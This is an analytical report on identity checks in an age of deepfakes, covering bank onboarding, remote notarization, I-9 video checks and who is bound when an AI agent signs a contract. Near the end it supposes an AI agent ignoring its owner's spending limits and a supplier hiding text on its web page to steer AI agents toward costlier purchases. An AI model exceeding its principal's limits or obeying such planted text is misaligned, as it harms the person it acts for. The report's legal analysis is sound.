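An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to get past even a good check. Suppose a bank stops 99% of synthetic attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^n.

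| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, 99% check | Same, with a device check that blocks nine in ten beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A limit on attempts changes how far down the table an attacker can go. If the bank allows three tries for each identity document, a criminal with one stolen passport has about a 3% chance of success, and a hundred tries would require 34 documents. That is an obstacle for a casual thief, but it would not have stopped the man in Amsterdam, who obtained documents through a false advertisement. The bank can also limit the tries from each phone, in which case an attacker needs more phones, or software that makes one phone look like many.

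A device check lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. The last column assumes that the bank's app detects nine in ten sessions in which the picture doesn't come from a real camera, and that the face check would have stopped the same share of those sessions as of the ones the app misses. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds, so the criminal needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of getting through.

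The two measures are easiest to compare by how much they add to a criminal's costs. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an open account costs the criminal *c/p* on average. At invented prices of $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, an account costs $100. If the limit forces the criminal to buy a new stolen identity for $15 after every three tries, each attempt costs $6 and an account costs $600. Adding the device check raises that to $6,000. The bank only has to make an account cost more than a criminal can earn from it before the bank closes it.

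The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and in real attacks they rarely are. A rate of 1% could mean that any fake has a one in a hundred chance of passing, or that one technique in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never do. In the second case, repeating a failed technique gains nothing, but whoever finds the one that works can open accounts until somebody notices. The Amsterdam and Hong Kong cases look more like the second. In both, the attackers used one method repeatedly, and in Hong Kong it worked most of the time.

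Repetition can also help the bank. If its staff have only a 2% chance of noticing something wrong with each fraudulent account, they have a 61% chance of noticing at least one among 47. The bank can then search for others that share a phone, an address or a pattern of payments. In Amsterdam the man had started each selfie from his own face, so comparing every new selfie with those of existing customers might have exposed him early. But with a million customers and software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, each honest applicant would match about 100 other people. The bank would have to combine the face match with other clues, and it would be holding a searchable collection of its customers' faces.

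Limits on attempts and device checks also block honest customers. If a genuine customer fails at random 5% of the time because of poor light, three tries leave about one in 8,000 locked out. But many failures have causes that persist from one try to the next. A woman whose passport portrait is nine years old, or whose phone is too old for the device check, will probably fail all three. The same measures will stop a customer who has authorized an AI agent to open her account, even though the US rule requires the bank to identify the customer, not whoever fills in the form.

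### Reforms that add a check and reforms that replace one

Some regulators have responded by calling for more tests of the face on the screen, while others have let banks rely on something an impostor cannot generate.

FinCEN's November 2024 alert described criminals using deepfakes to open accounts and listed warning signs, such as an applicant who looks much younger than the stated date of birth suggests or who uses outside webcam software during a live check. FinCEN also gave banks a common key term for their suspicious activity reports so that analysts could find the cases. It recommended live audio or video checks, among other measures. It acknowledged that criminals might respond with synthetic media, but hoped their responses would contain inconsistencies. The alert gave banks useful intelligence, but they still had to judge applicants by face and voice.

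NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, sort identity proofing into three *identity assurance levels*. At the first level, the provider confirms that the claimed identity exists and takes some steps to connect the applicant to it. The second requires more evidence and a stricter comparison. The third requires a trained agent to attend an on-site session with the applicant and collect a biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint. According to iProov and Brightside, the revision makes detecting injection attacks a required objective at the higher levels. This strengthens remote checks, while the on-site session at the third level avoids their weakness because the provider controls the camera. The guidelines are written for federal agencies, and banks may choose whether to adopt them.

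The next US proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), came from FinCEN and four bank regulators. It would extend identification duties to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. These companies now count as money transmitters, which must verify identity only for certain transactions. According to FinCEN's fact sheet, *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements*, the proposal keeps the old design, with the same four items, the same choice between documents and other methods, and the same "reasonable belief". The proposal would close a gap in who must check identity, but each company would again decide how well a remote check must work.

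The agencies went further in September 2026. In two new answers to frequently asked questions about the bank rule, FinCEN (2026) and the regulators confirmed that a bank may accept a government-issued verifiable digital credential, such as a mobile driver's licence, as a documentary check, in person or online. The issuer signs the data digitally, and the credential works only on the device it is tied to, after the holder enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint or face. The scans from the Amsterdam flat-hunters would have failed at a bank that required such a credential, because a picture of a licence does not contain the signature or the device's key.

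A mobile licence can replace the selfie, but the agencies stressed that the rule "neither requires nor prohibits" reliance on such credentials and that their answers changed no legal requirement. A bank that accepts either a mobile licence or a scan with a selfie is only as safe as the second method, since an impostor will choose the easier one. If a state issues the licence remotely after a selfie check, that check has the same weakness, although the state can compare the selfie with its own portrait of the driver.

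Banks can get a similar benefit from the chip in a passport, without a new credential. The issuing state signs the data on the chip, including the portrait, and most recent phones can read it when the passport touches them. If a bank requires this, it learns that the applicant probably has the passport itself, so a stolen scan is no longer enough. The bank still has to check that the applicant is the person in the portrait, because the passport may be stolen.

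European regulators have leaned towards replacing remote document checks with electronic identity. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets firms verify a customer with either an identity document or an official electronic identity. Draft standards that the European Banking Authority put out for consultation in March 2025 would have made electronic identity the normal method for remote checks. A firm could have used a photographed document and a remote check only if the customer could not reasonably be expected to have an electronic identity. The strength of this system depends on how many people qualify for the exception, because impostors will claim to have no electronic identity if anyone can do so.

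In 2017, Mexico's banking regulator changed its rules so that banks would compare a customer's fingerprints with the records behind the national voter card. This is a better check because it no longer depends on a portrait that the applicant supplied, and a forged or stolen card is not enough to pass it. It suits a branch, where the bank owns the scanner. If customers scanned their fingerprints with their own phones, the bank would again be trusting a signal that the customer controls, and customers could not change their fingerprints if the data leaked.

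### Does a flexible standard already adapt?

Defenders of the US approach can say that no new rule is needed. "Reasonable belief" is a standard that becomes harder to meet as fakes improve, and after the Amsterdam and Hong Kong cases, a selfie match alone is hard to call a reasonable basis for belief. Banks must consider the risks of each way of opening an account, and guidance already directs them to go beyond the four basic items.

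That defence is right about the text, but a bank learns that a check has failed only when it catches someone, so undetected frauds do not prompt it to revise its beliefs. The harm also falls largely on others. Criminals used the ABN AMRO accounts to defraud people over the telephone, while the court awarded the bank about €13,000 in compensation. In the United States, the Treasury made the identification rule under the Bank Secrecy Act, which gives a person whose name an impostor used no right to sue the bank for breaking the rule.

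Supervisors could press banks to strengthen their identity checks, but the standard gives them little to measure against. Banks must verify identity only "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and the FDIC (2024) reminds examiners that minor weaknesses alone do not make a bank's programme inadequate. An examiner who finds a selfie check with no protection against injection must decide whether that weakness is minor, with no required error rate or test for comparison. Banks do face large penalties, and iProov cites the $3.09 billion that TD Bank had to pay in 2024. But that case is weak evidence that regulators punish poor identity checks, because the bank's central failure was not monitoring trillions of dollars in transactions.

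Regulators could fix much of this with a modest change that still lets banks choose their methods. They could require banks that open accounts remotely to have an independent laboratory test the whole process, with injected media as well as masks, and to report both error rates to their supervisor. Banks could then support their "reasonable belief" with measured error rates, and supervisors could see when those rates got worse. Publishing the results could help criminals pick the weakest target, but confidential reporting would avoid that. Testing would be a heavier expense for a small credit union than for a national bank, which is a reason for small institutions to share a tested service or move sooner to signed credentials, where the bank checks a signature instead of guessing whether a face is real.

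## Notarization and the meaning of personal appearance

A bank that opens accounts by phone can use software to check the applicant's face, but in a notarization a human official watches the signer. Until Virginia changed its law in 2011, US notaries and signers had to meet in the same room. By mid-2024, 47 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws that let notaries work over live video. These laws count a video call as personal appearance, which assumes that the video shows the person who is actually on the call.

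### What a notary certifies

The usual notarial act for a deed is an acknowledgment. Under the Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026), the notary certifies that she knows the signer or has proof of his identity, and that he admitted in her presence to signing voluntarily for the document's stated purpose. The National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised*, a 2024 analysis of deepfakes, cites state laws that also concern the signer's mental capacity. A notary may therefore vouch for the signer's identity, willingness and awareness, but not for the fairness of the deed or the signer's ownership of the house.

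Meeting in person helps a notary check a signer's identity, willingness and awareness. A Georgia General Assembly bill defines physical presence as being close enough to see, hear and talk to someone and to exchange "tangible identification credentials". A notary who holds the signer's identity card can feel whether it is a crude forgery and compare the portrait with the signer's face. An impostor has to appear in person and risk arrest on the spot. The notary can also see who came with the signer and ask any companion to wait outside. She can smell alcohol, or notice that the signer does not know what day it is.

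In 1984 the US Supreme Court called a notary's duties "essentially clerical and ministerial". The association, which represents notaries, replies that state laws now leave much more to their judgement.

### When a video call counts as being there

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Wills Act* (2019) is a model law that states may adopt. It defines "electronic presence" as a relationship between people in different places who communicate in real time "to the same extent as if the individuals were physically present". The commission put the definition in brackets, which mark text that a state can leave out. Utah kept the definition when it adopted the *Uniform Electronic Wills Act* (2020), so witnesses there can watch over video as someone signs a will.

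Utah's notary law reaches the same result in a different way. A signer is "in the presence of the notary" if he is physically close enough to see and hear her, or if the two can communicate simultaneously "by sight and sound" through an approved device. Under the Utah Legislature's *Remote notarization procedures* (2026), a lawful remote notarization also "satisfies any provision of state law that requires an individual to personally appear". Legislators kept that sentence when they amended the section this year. The provision saved them from finding and rewriting every older statute that mentions appearing before a notary, but it also allows video under statutes whose drafters had only physical meetings in mind.

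Both definitions concern "individuals", so an AI acting alone is not present under either. A criminal who uses AI to appear on video with someone else's face is a harder case, because he is an individual and is talking to the notary in real time. The drafters had no reason to settle whether he communicates "by sight" when the notary sees another man's face.

### Identifying a signer on a screen

Remote online notarization (RON) usually begins on a commercial platform. The signer uploads the document, the platform checks his identity, and he joins a recorded video call in which the notary questions him and watches him sign. The law allows several ways to establish his identity.

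| Method | What the notary relies on | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge | Her own recognition of the signer | A live imitation of someone she knows |
| Credible witness | The oath of a person who knows the signer | An accomplice who will lie, or an imitation of a witness she knows |
| Credential analysis | A company's check of photographs of an identity card | A stolen card or a good forgery |
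| Knowledge questions | Answers drawn from the signer's records | The victim's data, or a relative who knows the answers |

A notary who does not know the signer normally has to combine methods of identification. In *credential analysis*, the signer photographs the front and back of a driver's licence or passport, and a specialist company examines the pictures. Like the document check in a banking app, this cannot detect someone using another person's genuine document. The association describes how a criminal could also obtain a real passport that two people can use, by submitting a blend of their faces, because US passport applicants supply their own photographs.

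The knowledge questions come from credit files and public records. The signer might see five options and have to pick out last month's mortgage balance, or the one address where he has never lived. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes. Proof (2025), a company that runs a notarization platform, says the premise is that only the true owner of an identity would know the answers.

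The test relies heavily on that premise. At the required pass mark, someone who guesses all five answers passes about 0.7% of the time. If he already knows two answers, his chance is 10%, and if he knows three, it is 36%. The test therefore turns away guessers but not people with the victim's records. A real owner who gets each question right 85% of the time also fails about once in six attempts. The two-minute limit once made it hard to look things up during the test, but it is much less of an obstacle to software that has already gathered the victim's addresses and loans and can search them in a second.

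A deepfake doesn't help anyone answer the questions, and the association calls the document check and the questions together "formidable obstacles". Relatives can get past both more easily than strangers can. A husband may have access to his wife's licence and know what they owe on the house. Before deepfakes, he would still have needed a woman who looked like her to appear on camera.

Utah lets platforms replace the questions with biometric analysis, such as facial recognition or a voiceprint. That would stop a stranger who knows the answers, but a face or voice match taken from the same call would rely on the same video and audio that the notary sees and hears.

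A credible witness can swear to a signer's identity. In Utah, the notary need not know the witness, who can show an identity document instead. The signer must still send an image of his own identification, but the second check then applies to the witness. An impostor could recruit a real person to pass every check under her own name and lie about who the impostor is. This fraud doesn't require AI, and it leaves investigators with a real name to follow.

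### The signer whom the notary knows

A notary's personal knowledge of a signer used to be the best evidence of identity. Utah requires familiarity "sufficient to eliminate every reasonable doubt" about identity, a higher standard than any identity card meets. Because this evidence was so strong, lawmakers excused known signers from the other checks. In Utah, a remote notary needs documentary evidence only for people she does not know. Alabama lets a remote notary rely on either personal knowledge or two identity documents together with a search of data sources.

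That exemption made sense when the signer and notary met in person, because a stranger could hardly pass for a neighbour of twenty years. On video, the notary recognizes a picture and a voice, and an impostor who successfully fakes both gets through without a document check or questions. The association lists this among the scenarios most open to deepfakes, along with the imitation of a witness whom the notary knows. It suggests that states may want to stop allowing identification by personal knowledge for remote signers. California's online rules already exclude both personal knowledge and credible witnesses.

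The weakness is easier to spot in the statutes than to exploit. A criminal has to learn that a particular owner knows a particular notary, and then impersonate the owner in conversation with that notary. The most likely offender is again a relative, who knows the family's notary and has hours of home video of the owner.

Repeal would also remove a useful safeguard. Inman (2026), a property news service, reports a case in which a title insurer's staff became suspicious of a deed to a vacant property. They knew the local notary whose seal was on it, so they telephoned her, and she said the signature was not hers. Knowing her helped because they contacted her through a channel they already trusted. A state could keep personal knowledge as a way to identify signers but have the notary call the signer on a number she has long used for him, or agree a keyword with him beforehand, as the association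 advises.

### Deepfakes in real notarizations

When the association published its analysis in 2024, it knew of no attempts to use a deepfake in an actual remote notarization. It thought such an attack was feasible but laborious, because an impostor would need a live likeness of the victim, a cloned voice and usually a way to feed them into the session in place of the camera.

In April 2026, Proof announced that it had stopped someone who impersonated the owner of a vacant lot in Maryland on live video, in a sale worth roughly $100,000. According to JBizNews' *'An endless battle'*, which republished the story, a Proof manager demonstrated the technique by putting another face over his own, which took him 15 minutes to set up with commercial software. In March, the company had begun alerting notaries during sessions when its software suspected a deepfake, according to release notes from Proof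 (2026).

Inman's example comes from Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial. Two supposed sellers joined a notarization call with identity cards that had passed the automated checks, and they knew the property well. When one of them stood up, the image of his face distorted. An employee asked both to put their hands in front of their faces, take off their glasses and stand, and the images kept distorting.

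Neither account is strong evidence of how often this happens. Maughan's case is a composite of several similar transactions, and the Maryland report relies on claims by a company that sells the protection. Both also describe failed frauds, while a successful fraud on an empty lot can stay hidden until the owner tries to sell the lot or a builder arrives. But the reports do show that the association's 2024 statement is out of date.

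### Alabama's duty to refuse

Alabama's *SB292* (2026), a law against title fraud, took effect on October 1. A notary must now refuse a remote notarization if she "becomes aware" that the technology is not secure or that the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated". The signer must also be in the United States.

An Alabama owner can still have a deed notarized over video, although the title of the act includes the words "to prohibit remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions". The enacted text excludes only absentee ballot applications, absentee affidavits and other voting documents from remote notarization. The phrase in the title looks like a leftover, since the companion bill, the Alabama Legislature's *HB426* (2026), would have barred remote notarization of some property documents as introduced. The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking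 Report* (2026) mistakenly repeats the phrase in its summary of the law.

The location rule is easy for a criminal to evade. Alabama does not tell the notary how to find out where the signer is, and an impostor can give an Ohio address and route his connection through that state. The rule does stop an honest owner working in Germany, who will give his real location and have to make other arrangements.

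The duty to refuse is more useful, although it depends on what the notary happens to notice. She does not have to test the image, so if she watches inattentively and sees nothing odd, she has not become aware of anything and has broken no duty. Platform alerts may give the duty more force than the statute does on its own, because a notary who has just seen a warning of a likely deepfake would struggle to argue later that she was unaware of it.

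### Can a notary spot a synthetic face?

The association advises notaries to check that the signer blinks and changes expression naturally, and to look for skin that does not match the signer's age, odd reflections in glasses and lip movements out of sync with the words. Notaries can also ask the signer to wave, clap or shrug. Proof's manager said that current tools handle hands especially badly, and in his demonstration his own face appeared over his fingers.

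These tricks caught the composite sellers, and they are well suited to detecting a criminal who controls a mask in real time, because the software has to redraw the false face whenever something crosses it. But they exploit flaws in today's software, and an attacker who knows about the hand test can rehearse it and buy a tool that passes. If a statute required notaries to ask for a wave, they would soon be approving the better fakes, so the list of tests belongs in guidance that a state official can change within weeks.

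Notaries also get little practice at spotting deepfakes. Suppose one remote session in 10,000 involves a deepfake. A notary who handles five sessions a day for 250 days a year would meet one about every eight years, and she would probably not learn whether she had missed it. A platform or a national title insurer sees attempts from many states and can warn its staff after the first. Maughan's argument favours large companies like his own, but the arithmetic supports it. This suggests placing the duty to detect fakes mainly on the platform, and requiring the notary to stop when the platform or her own observation gives her reason to.

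Alabama and Utah require recordings, which notaries must keep for seven and ten years respectively. As detection software improves, investigators can therefore run it on old sessions. Thun (2024), in *3 important things notaries need to know about AI fraud*, adds that knowing they are being recorded may deter criminals. A deepfake weakens that deterrent, because the recording shows the victim's face instead of the criminal's. The recording may even count against the victim, who has to explain to a court why a video shows her signing away her land.

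### California's delay

California passed its Online Notarization Act in 2023, but its notaries cannot use it until the Secretary of State finishes a supporting computer system, which is due by January 1, 2030 and could be delayed further. The law already treats appearing by video as satisfying any state requirement to appear before a notary, as long as the sound and picture are continuous and clear.

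This year's amendments, signed into law on September 18, are mostly administrative. According to CalMatters' *AB 1977* (2026), notaries seeking reappointment must pass an exam, and platforms must renew their registration every year. Notaries cannot charge their fee for an online act they do not complete, so a notary who ends a call because the signer's face looks suspicious loses her fee. She can still recover the platform's cost if finishing would have broken the law.

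None of these changes directly addresses deepfakes. An older provision that requires a notary to end the session if she cannot see and understand everyone clearly may help more. If a signer's face breaks up as he moves, she can stop without deciding whether the picture is fake or the connection is poor.

*Notaries public* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, recommends the law but raises more doubt about video notarization than the law reflects. It says in a footnote that commercial software can already swap a caller's face in Zoom or Teams, and that it is unclear how long a video notarization can be treated as equivalent to appearing in person. Legislators have three years to consider this question.

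Deepfakes can still reach California's land records while the state waits, because it recognizes notarizations from other states. Californians have used online notaries elsewhere for years, and an impostor can do the same, choosing a state that accepts the identity checks he is best able to beat. A bill in Congress would require every state to recognize the others' notarizations, which would give impostors that choice nationwide.

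### A willing signer behind an avatar

Suppose a woman whose illness has left her unable to speak or move her face wants to sell her house. She appears on the video call as an animated likeness that speaks her typed words in a copy of her old voice. She owns the house, has consented and understands the sale. An Alabama notary would still have to refuse, because her image appears artificially generated and the act has no exception for consent.

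The result would differ if she used only the synthetic voice, because Alabama's duty concerns the image and a real face with an artificial voice does not trigger it. That helps her, but it also means the duty's wording does not cover a cloned voice. An electronic wills bill that the New Jersey Legislature (2023) considered shows one way to provide for assistive tools. Its definition of communication technology includes tools that help someone with a vision, hearing or speech impairment to communicate, where this is necessary and consistent with other law.

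Older law on signatures offers a better guide. Utah's electronic wills act lets another person sign in the testator's name if the testator directs it and is consciously present. The law has long accepted a substitute for a person's own signature, as long as somebody can confirm the person's decision. A notary could treat the avatar the same way. She could check the woman's identity documents, ask to see her face beside the avatar, and have a witness in the room confirm that the woman is typing the answers herself. The notary should not rely on the avatar's smile as a sign of willingness, because software may have generated it.

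### A real signer under pressure

Proof of identity can't show whether someone is signing freely. An elderly man may pass the document check, answer the questions correctly and tell the notary that he is signing freely, while a nephew who may be pressuring him stands behind the laptop. Deepfake detection would clear him, and so would any stronger proof of identity, because his face is real and he is who he claims to be.

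Notaries are supposed to catch this too. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Notaries Public* (2026) describes the notary as an impartial witness who guards against fraud or coercion. In an office, the notary could have spoken to the uncle alone. Over video, most platforms show only the signer's head. She can ask him to turn the camera round the room, but the nephew can keep out of the shot.

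Alabama's law on coerced signers is stricter for remote notaries than for those who meet signers in person. A remote notary must refuse if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the signer is under duress, while an in-person notary is only "not obligated" to proceed if she believes the signer is acting under coercion. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026) criticizes this difference and argues for one standard. The difference is hard to defend, since an in-person notary can see more than a remote one.

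Deepfakes could also make coercion easier to hide. A nephew with his uncle's licence and bank statements could show the notary a calm, lucid imitation of his uncle while the real man lay confused in the next room. The notary would then be judging whether the imitation, rather than the uncle, seemed willing and aware.

### Showing papers to an employer by video

US employers must examine documents that prove a new worker's identity and right to work, and record the check on Form I-9. They used to do this with the physical documents in front of them. In July 2023 the Department of Homeland Security announced an alternative for employers in good standing with E-Verify, the government's online system for checking the details on the form.

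The employee sends copies of the documents and then holds up the same documents in a live video call. According to NAFSA, an association for international education, the employer keeps the copies and ticks a box to record that it used video. The employer applies the same test as it would in person. EY (2023) explains that the documents must reasonably appear to be genuine and to relate to the person who presents them.

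The remote identity check for new hires is much less demanding than a remote notarization, since it doesn't require knowledge questions or a recording. E-Verify, like a bank's database check, can miss a stolen identity because the details are true. The remote check works best when the new worker then comes to the office, since colleagues will notice if a different person arrives. If the job is entirely remote, the impostor from the video call can keep up the impersonation at every meeting.

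Enforcement focuses on paperwork. Foley & Lardner's *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations* reports that an employer now commits a substantive violation if it records use of the video procedure without being enrolled in E-Verify. Fines for these violations range from $288 to $2,861 per form in 2026. An enrolled employer that accepts a convincing fake has probably done everything the rule requires.

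According to the immigration law firm Fragomen, an employer must allow a physical examination of documents for any employee who cannot or will not use video. This protects honest workers who distrust the technology. An employer worried about impostors has to insist on seeing employees in person, which it remains free to do.

### Fraud on paper and fraud online

The association's last resort is to return to physical meetings, at least for deeds, mortgages and powers of attorney. Whether that would reduce fraud depends on how criminals already commit it with paper documents. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Preventing Seller Impersonation Fraud in Residential and Commercial Transactions* warns of forged identification and fake notary stamps. A criminal with a fake stamp does not need to meet a notary or fake anyone's appearance.

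Even an honest notary may check less in person than on video. Alabama requires one photo identity card from a stranger who appears in person, but two documents and a data search from a stranger on video. An in-person signer leaves a signature and, if the notary keeps a journal, a line or two in it. Human impostors may have fooled remote notaries too, as the plaintiff alleged in the first US lawsuit over a remote notarization, described in DLA Piper's *RON technology does not replace notarial duties* (2022).

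The available numbers do not show whether paper or online notarization is safer. Inman cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Realtors in which vacant land made up 62% of reported title fraud cases and owner-occupied homes 12%. Those figures show that criminals prefer property nobody is watching, but they do not separate paper deeds from online ones. Proof's chief executive says that fraud is returning to paper. The company sells online notarization and so has an interest in saying this, but one would also expect fraud to return to paper if online checks had improved. A study committee of the Uniform Law Commission, in slides presented at the NASS (2026) conference of state officials, links the growth of deed fraud to property records becoming available online, and those records help forgers whether they use paper or online notarization.

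A well-run online session is probably harder for a stranger with no inside knowledge to fool than a county office that accepts any plausible stamp. A careful notary in the same room gives better protection against relatives and anyone who pressures a real owner. Laws that declare the two kinds of appearance equal do not allow for this difference. States could keep allowing video for most documents but require a physical meeting for the riskiest ones, such as a power of attorney over an elderly person's money.

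Other protections do not depend on the signer's face. In an Arizona case that Maughan describes, a title company checked the seller's contact details against independent sources, found a mismatch and reached the real owner. Alabama's act requires settlement agents to verify sellers of certain vacant and absentee-owned properties that carry no mortgage. It also lets the state fund alerts that tell owners when somebody records a document against their land, and gives victims a court hearing within 30 days. To prevent the use of forged notary stamps, a Kansas bill would have required notaries to prove their own identity with a three-dimensional biometric system. Requiring every signer to appear at the notary's office would stop deepfakes, but it would not stop forged stamps unless the state also checked notaries' identities.

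## Electronic signatures and voice evidence

A notary checks who is signing a deed before it takes effect, but most contracts involve no notary. A customer can lease equipment or take out a loan by clicking a button, and nobody has to establish who clicked unless someone later denies having done so. A court must then determine who was responsible for the act, which lawyers call *attribution*.

A disputed signature can raise three questions: who signed, whether that person meant to sign, and whether they had authority to bind the party named in the contract. If an office manager clicks "accept" on a lease in her employer's name, her login may show that she clicked and her emails may show that she meant to, but she may have had no power to sign leases. A pen signature is at least some evidence of who made it, because handwriting varies from person to person. Every click looks the same, so a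 court needs other evidence of who clicked.

### A click can be a signature

In 2000 the US Congress passed the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN). Under its general rule, a contract or signature cannot be denied legal effect solely because it is electronic. The act defines an electronic signature as an "electronic sound, symbol, or process" attached to or logically associated with a record, which a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, has almost the same definition.

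A click, a typed name or a spoken "yes" on a recorded line can therefore be a signature. The definition requires a person and an intention to sign, but the seller does not have to check for either. Both acts exclude some documents, such as wills.

Under section 9 of UETA, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, a signature is attributed to someone if she made it herself. The other side may show this "in any manner", for example by showing that a security procedure works, such as a password or a code sent to a telephone. UETA does not state who has the burden of proof, so the ordinary rule of contract law applies, and whoever wants to enforce the contract must show that the other party more likely than not agreed to it. Maryland's separate statute on computer information, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, explicitly puts this burden on the relying party.

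Two California cases show how much proof a company needs. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a car dealer tried to enforce an arbitration agreement that bore an employee's name, a date and a time. He did not recall signing it. The dealer's manager asserted that he had, but did not explain how she knew, and the dealer lost. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer won because its witness described how the company issued private usernames and passwords, and the steps a person had to take to put a name on the signature line. That evidence shows that someone with the employee's password signed, but it identifies the employee only if nobody else had the password, which the company could not observe.

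Both acts also cover contracts that software makes. E-SIGN defines an *electronic agent* as a program used to start or respond to an action without an individual reviewing it at the time. Under UETA section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with a company's software by doing something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. E-SIGN adds the condition that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither act gives a seller a way to find out whose agent it is dealing with. Proposals to register AI agents would fill that gap.

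UETA's drafters mainly had automatic reordering systems in mind, and they assumed in their official comment that an electronic agent works within its preset programming. But they also anticipated that AI might produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They did not settle who pays when such an agent departs from its instructions.

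### Three levels of signature in the EU

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, amended in 2024, sorts electronic signatures by how strongly they tie a document to a signer. Under the regulation, a *signatory* is always a human being.

| Level | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic data that someone uses to sign, such as a typed name or a click | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic |
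| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, a way to identify her, signing data she can keep under her sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same, but it is usually stronger evidence |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device, and a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signer's identity | The same as a handwritten signature, throughout the EU |

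Advanced signatures usually rely on a pair of cryptographic keys. The signer keeps one key private, and her software uses it to compute a code from the document. Anyone can test the code with the matching public key, and the test fails if even one letter of the document has changed. A certificate links the public key to the signer's name. A successful test proves that somebody used the private key on that exact document, but identifying the signer depends on knowing who could use the key. The regulation therefore requires that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use the key "under his sole control".

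Sole control once suggested a smart card in the signer's wallet. Many providers now keep the keys in their own data centres, and the signer activates hers from a phone with a PIN or fingerprint. Anyone with the phone and the PIN can then sign as her, and so can an AI agent if she gives it the means to approve signatures. The agent's signatures would pass every technical test, although she would have given up the sole control that the tests are supposed to reflect. If she approves each signature herself, the agent cannot complete a deal while she is asleep. The regulation lets companies use an *electronic seal* instead, which shows that a document came from the company without indicating that any particular person signed it. Individuals have no equivalent for documents that their software signs.

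Before it issues a qualified certificate, a provider must verify the applicant's identity. It can do this in person or through a high-assurance electronic identity, such as the EU's new digital identity wallet. It can also accept a qualified signature the applicant already has, or use another method that an accredited assessor has confirmed identifies people with a high level of confidence. The last option allows remote checks of a document and a face, which have the same weaknesses here as they do at banks. In 2022 a researcher from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, got past several video identification services with edited footage of identity documents, and German health insurers had to stop using the method.

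A mistake at this stage affects every signature made with the certificate. German procedural law treats a document with a valid qualified signature as apparently genuine unless facts raise serious doubt that the named person made it, and French law presumes the signing method reliable until someone proves otherwise. A qualified signature is much harder to fake than a click, but if an impostor succeeds, these rules leave the person impersonated in a worse position than in the United States, where the seller has to persuade the court that the person signed.

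### One lease, signed three ways

Suppose Ellen Marsh owns a bakery in Massachusetts and has an online account with an equipment supplier. The supplier's records show that someone logged in to her account, ticked a box and leased an oven for three years at $900 a month, or $32,400 in all. Marsh refuses to pay.

In one version, a thief who had stolen Marsh's password signed the lease and had the oven delivered to a rented garage. The click was not her act, so the signature is not attributable to her and the lease does not bind her. The supplier has to prove that the signature was hers, and it loses if the court finds both versions equally likely. It could still win by showing that Marsh had let an employee order under her login for years, since she would then have led the supplier to trust whoever used it. She would also owe the rent if she found out about the lease and kept the oven anyway.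 The supplier's account terms may make her responsible for everything done with her password, but courts do not always enforce such terms.

Commercial bank transfers follow a harsher rule. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business customer may have to bear the loss from an unauthorized payment if the bank in good faith followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. A successful password check can therefore determine who bears the loss, as well as serve as evidence.

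In another version, Marsh told her AI agent to lease an oven for up to three years at no more than $1,000 a month, and the agent signed a lease. The lease binds her, although she never saw it. Section 14 removes the objection that no human reviewed the terms, and her intent to sign lies in her decision to send the agent. The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* explicitly attributes to a person the act of her "electronic agent". The Massachusetts wording mentions only the person, but the official comment to section 9 reaches the same result for a computer programmed to issue purchase orders.

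The supplier may have trouble proving this. It sees a login and a click, as it would if a thief had signed. Marsh's instructions are in her account with the agent's provider. If she regrets the lease and claims that a thief signed it, the supplier has to obtain her conversation with the agent through the courts before anyone deletes it.

Finally, suppose the agent ignored Marsh's limits and took a larger oven for five years at $1,400 a month, or $84,000 in total. The UETA comment treats software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for what it does. If Marsh had sent a human assistant, she could have argued that he exceeded his authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law published in 2006, does not allow that argument for software, which it classes among the "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

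The two approaches often give the same result. Marsh gave the agent her login, and the supplier had no way to know her limits, so she would probably lose even if the agent counted as her assistant. She would have a much better case if the supplier knew something was wrong, for example because the agent had sent the supplier's software its $1,000 monthly spending limit, or because the supplier had hidden text on its page to steer AI agents towards the more expensive oven. Contract law lets a party escape some mistakes that the other side knew or should have known about, but Marsh would have to prove that defence. UETA section 10 helps an individual undo her own mistake when she deals with another party's software that gave her no chance to correct it, but it does not cover a mistake by her own software.

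The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the trading platform reversed the deals. The court held that the platform had no right to do so. It asked whether the program's author had known that anyone would trade at such a price by mistake, and found that he had not. That test works for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, because its author chose the response. With an AI agent, nobody may ever have had the bad deal in mind.

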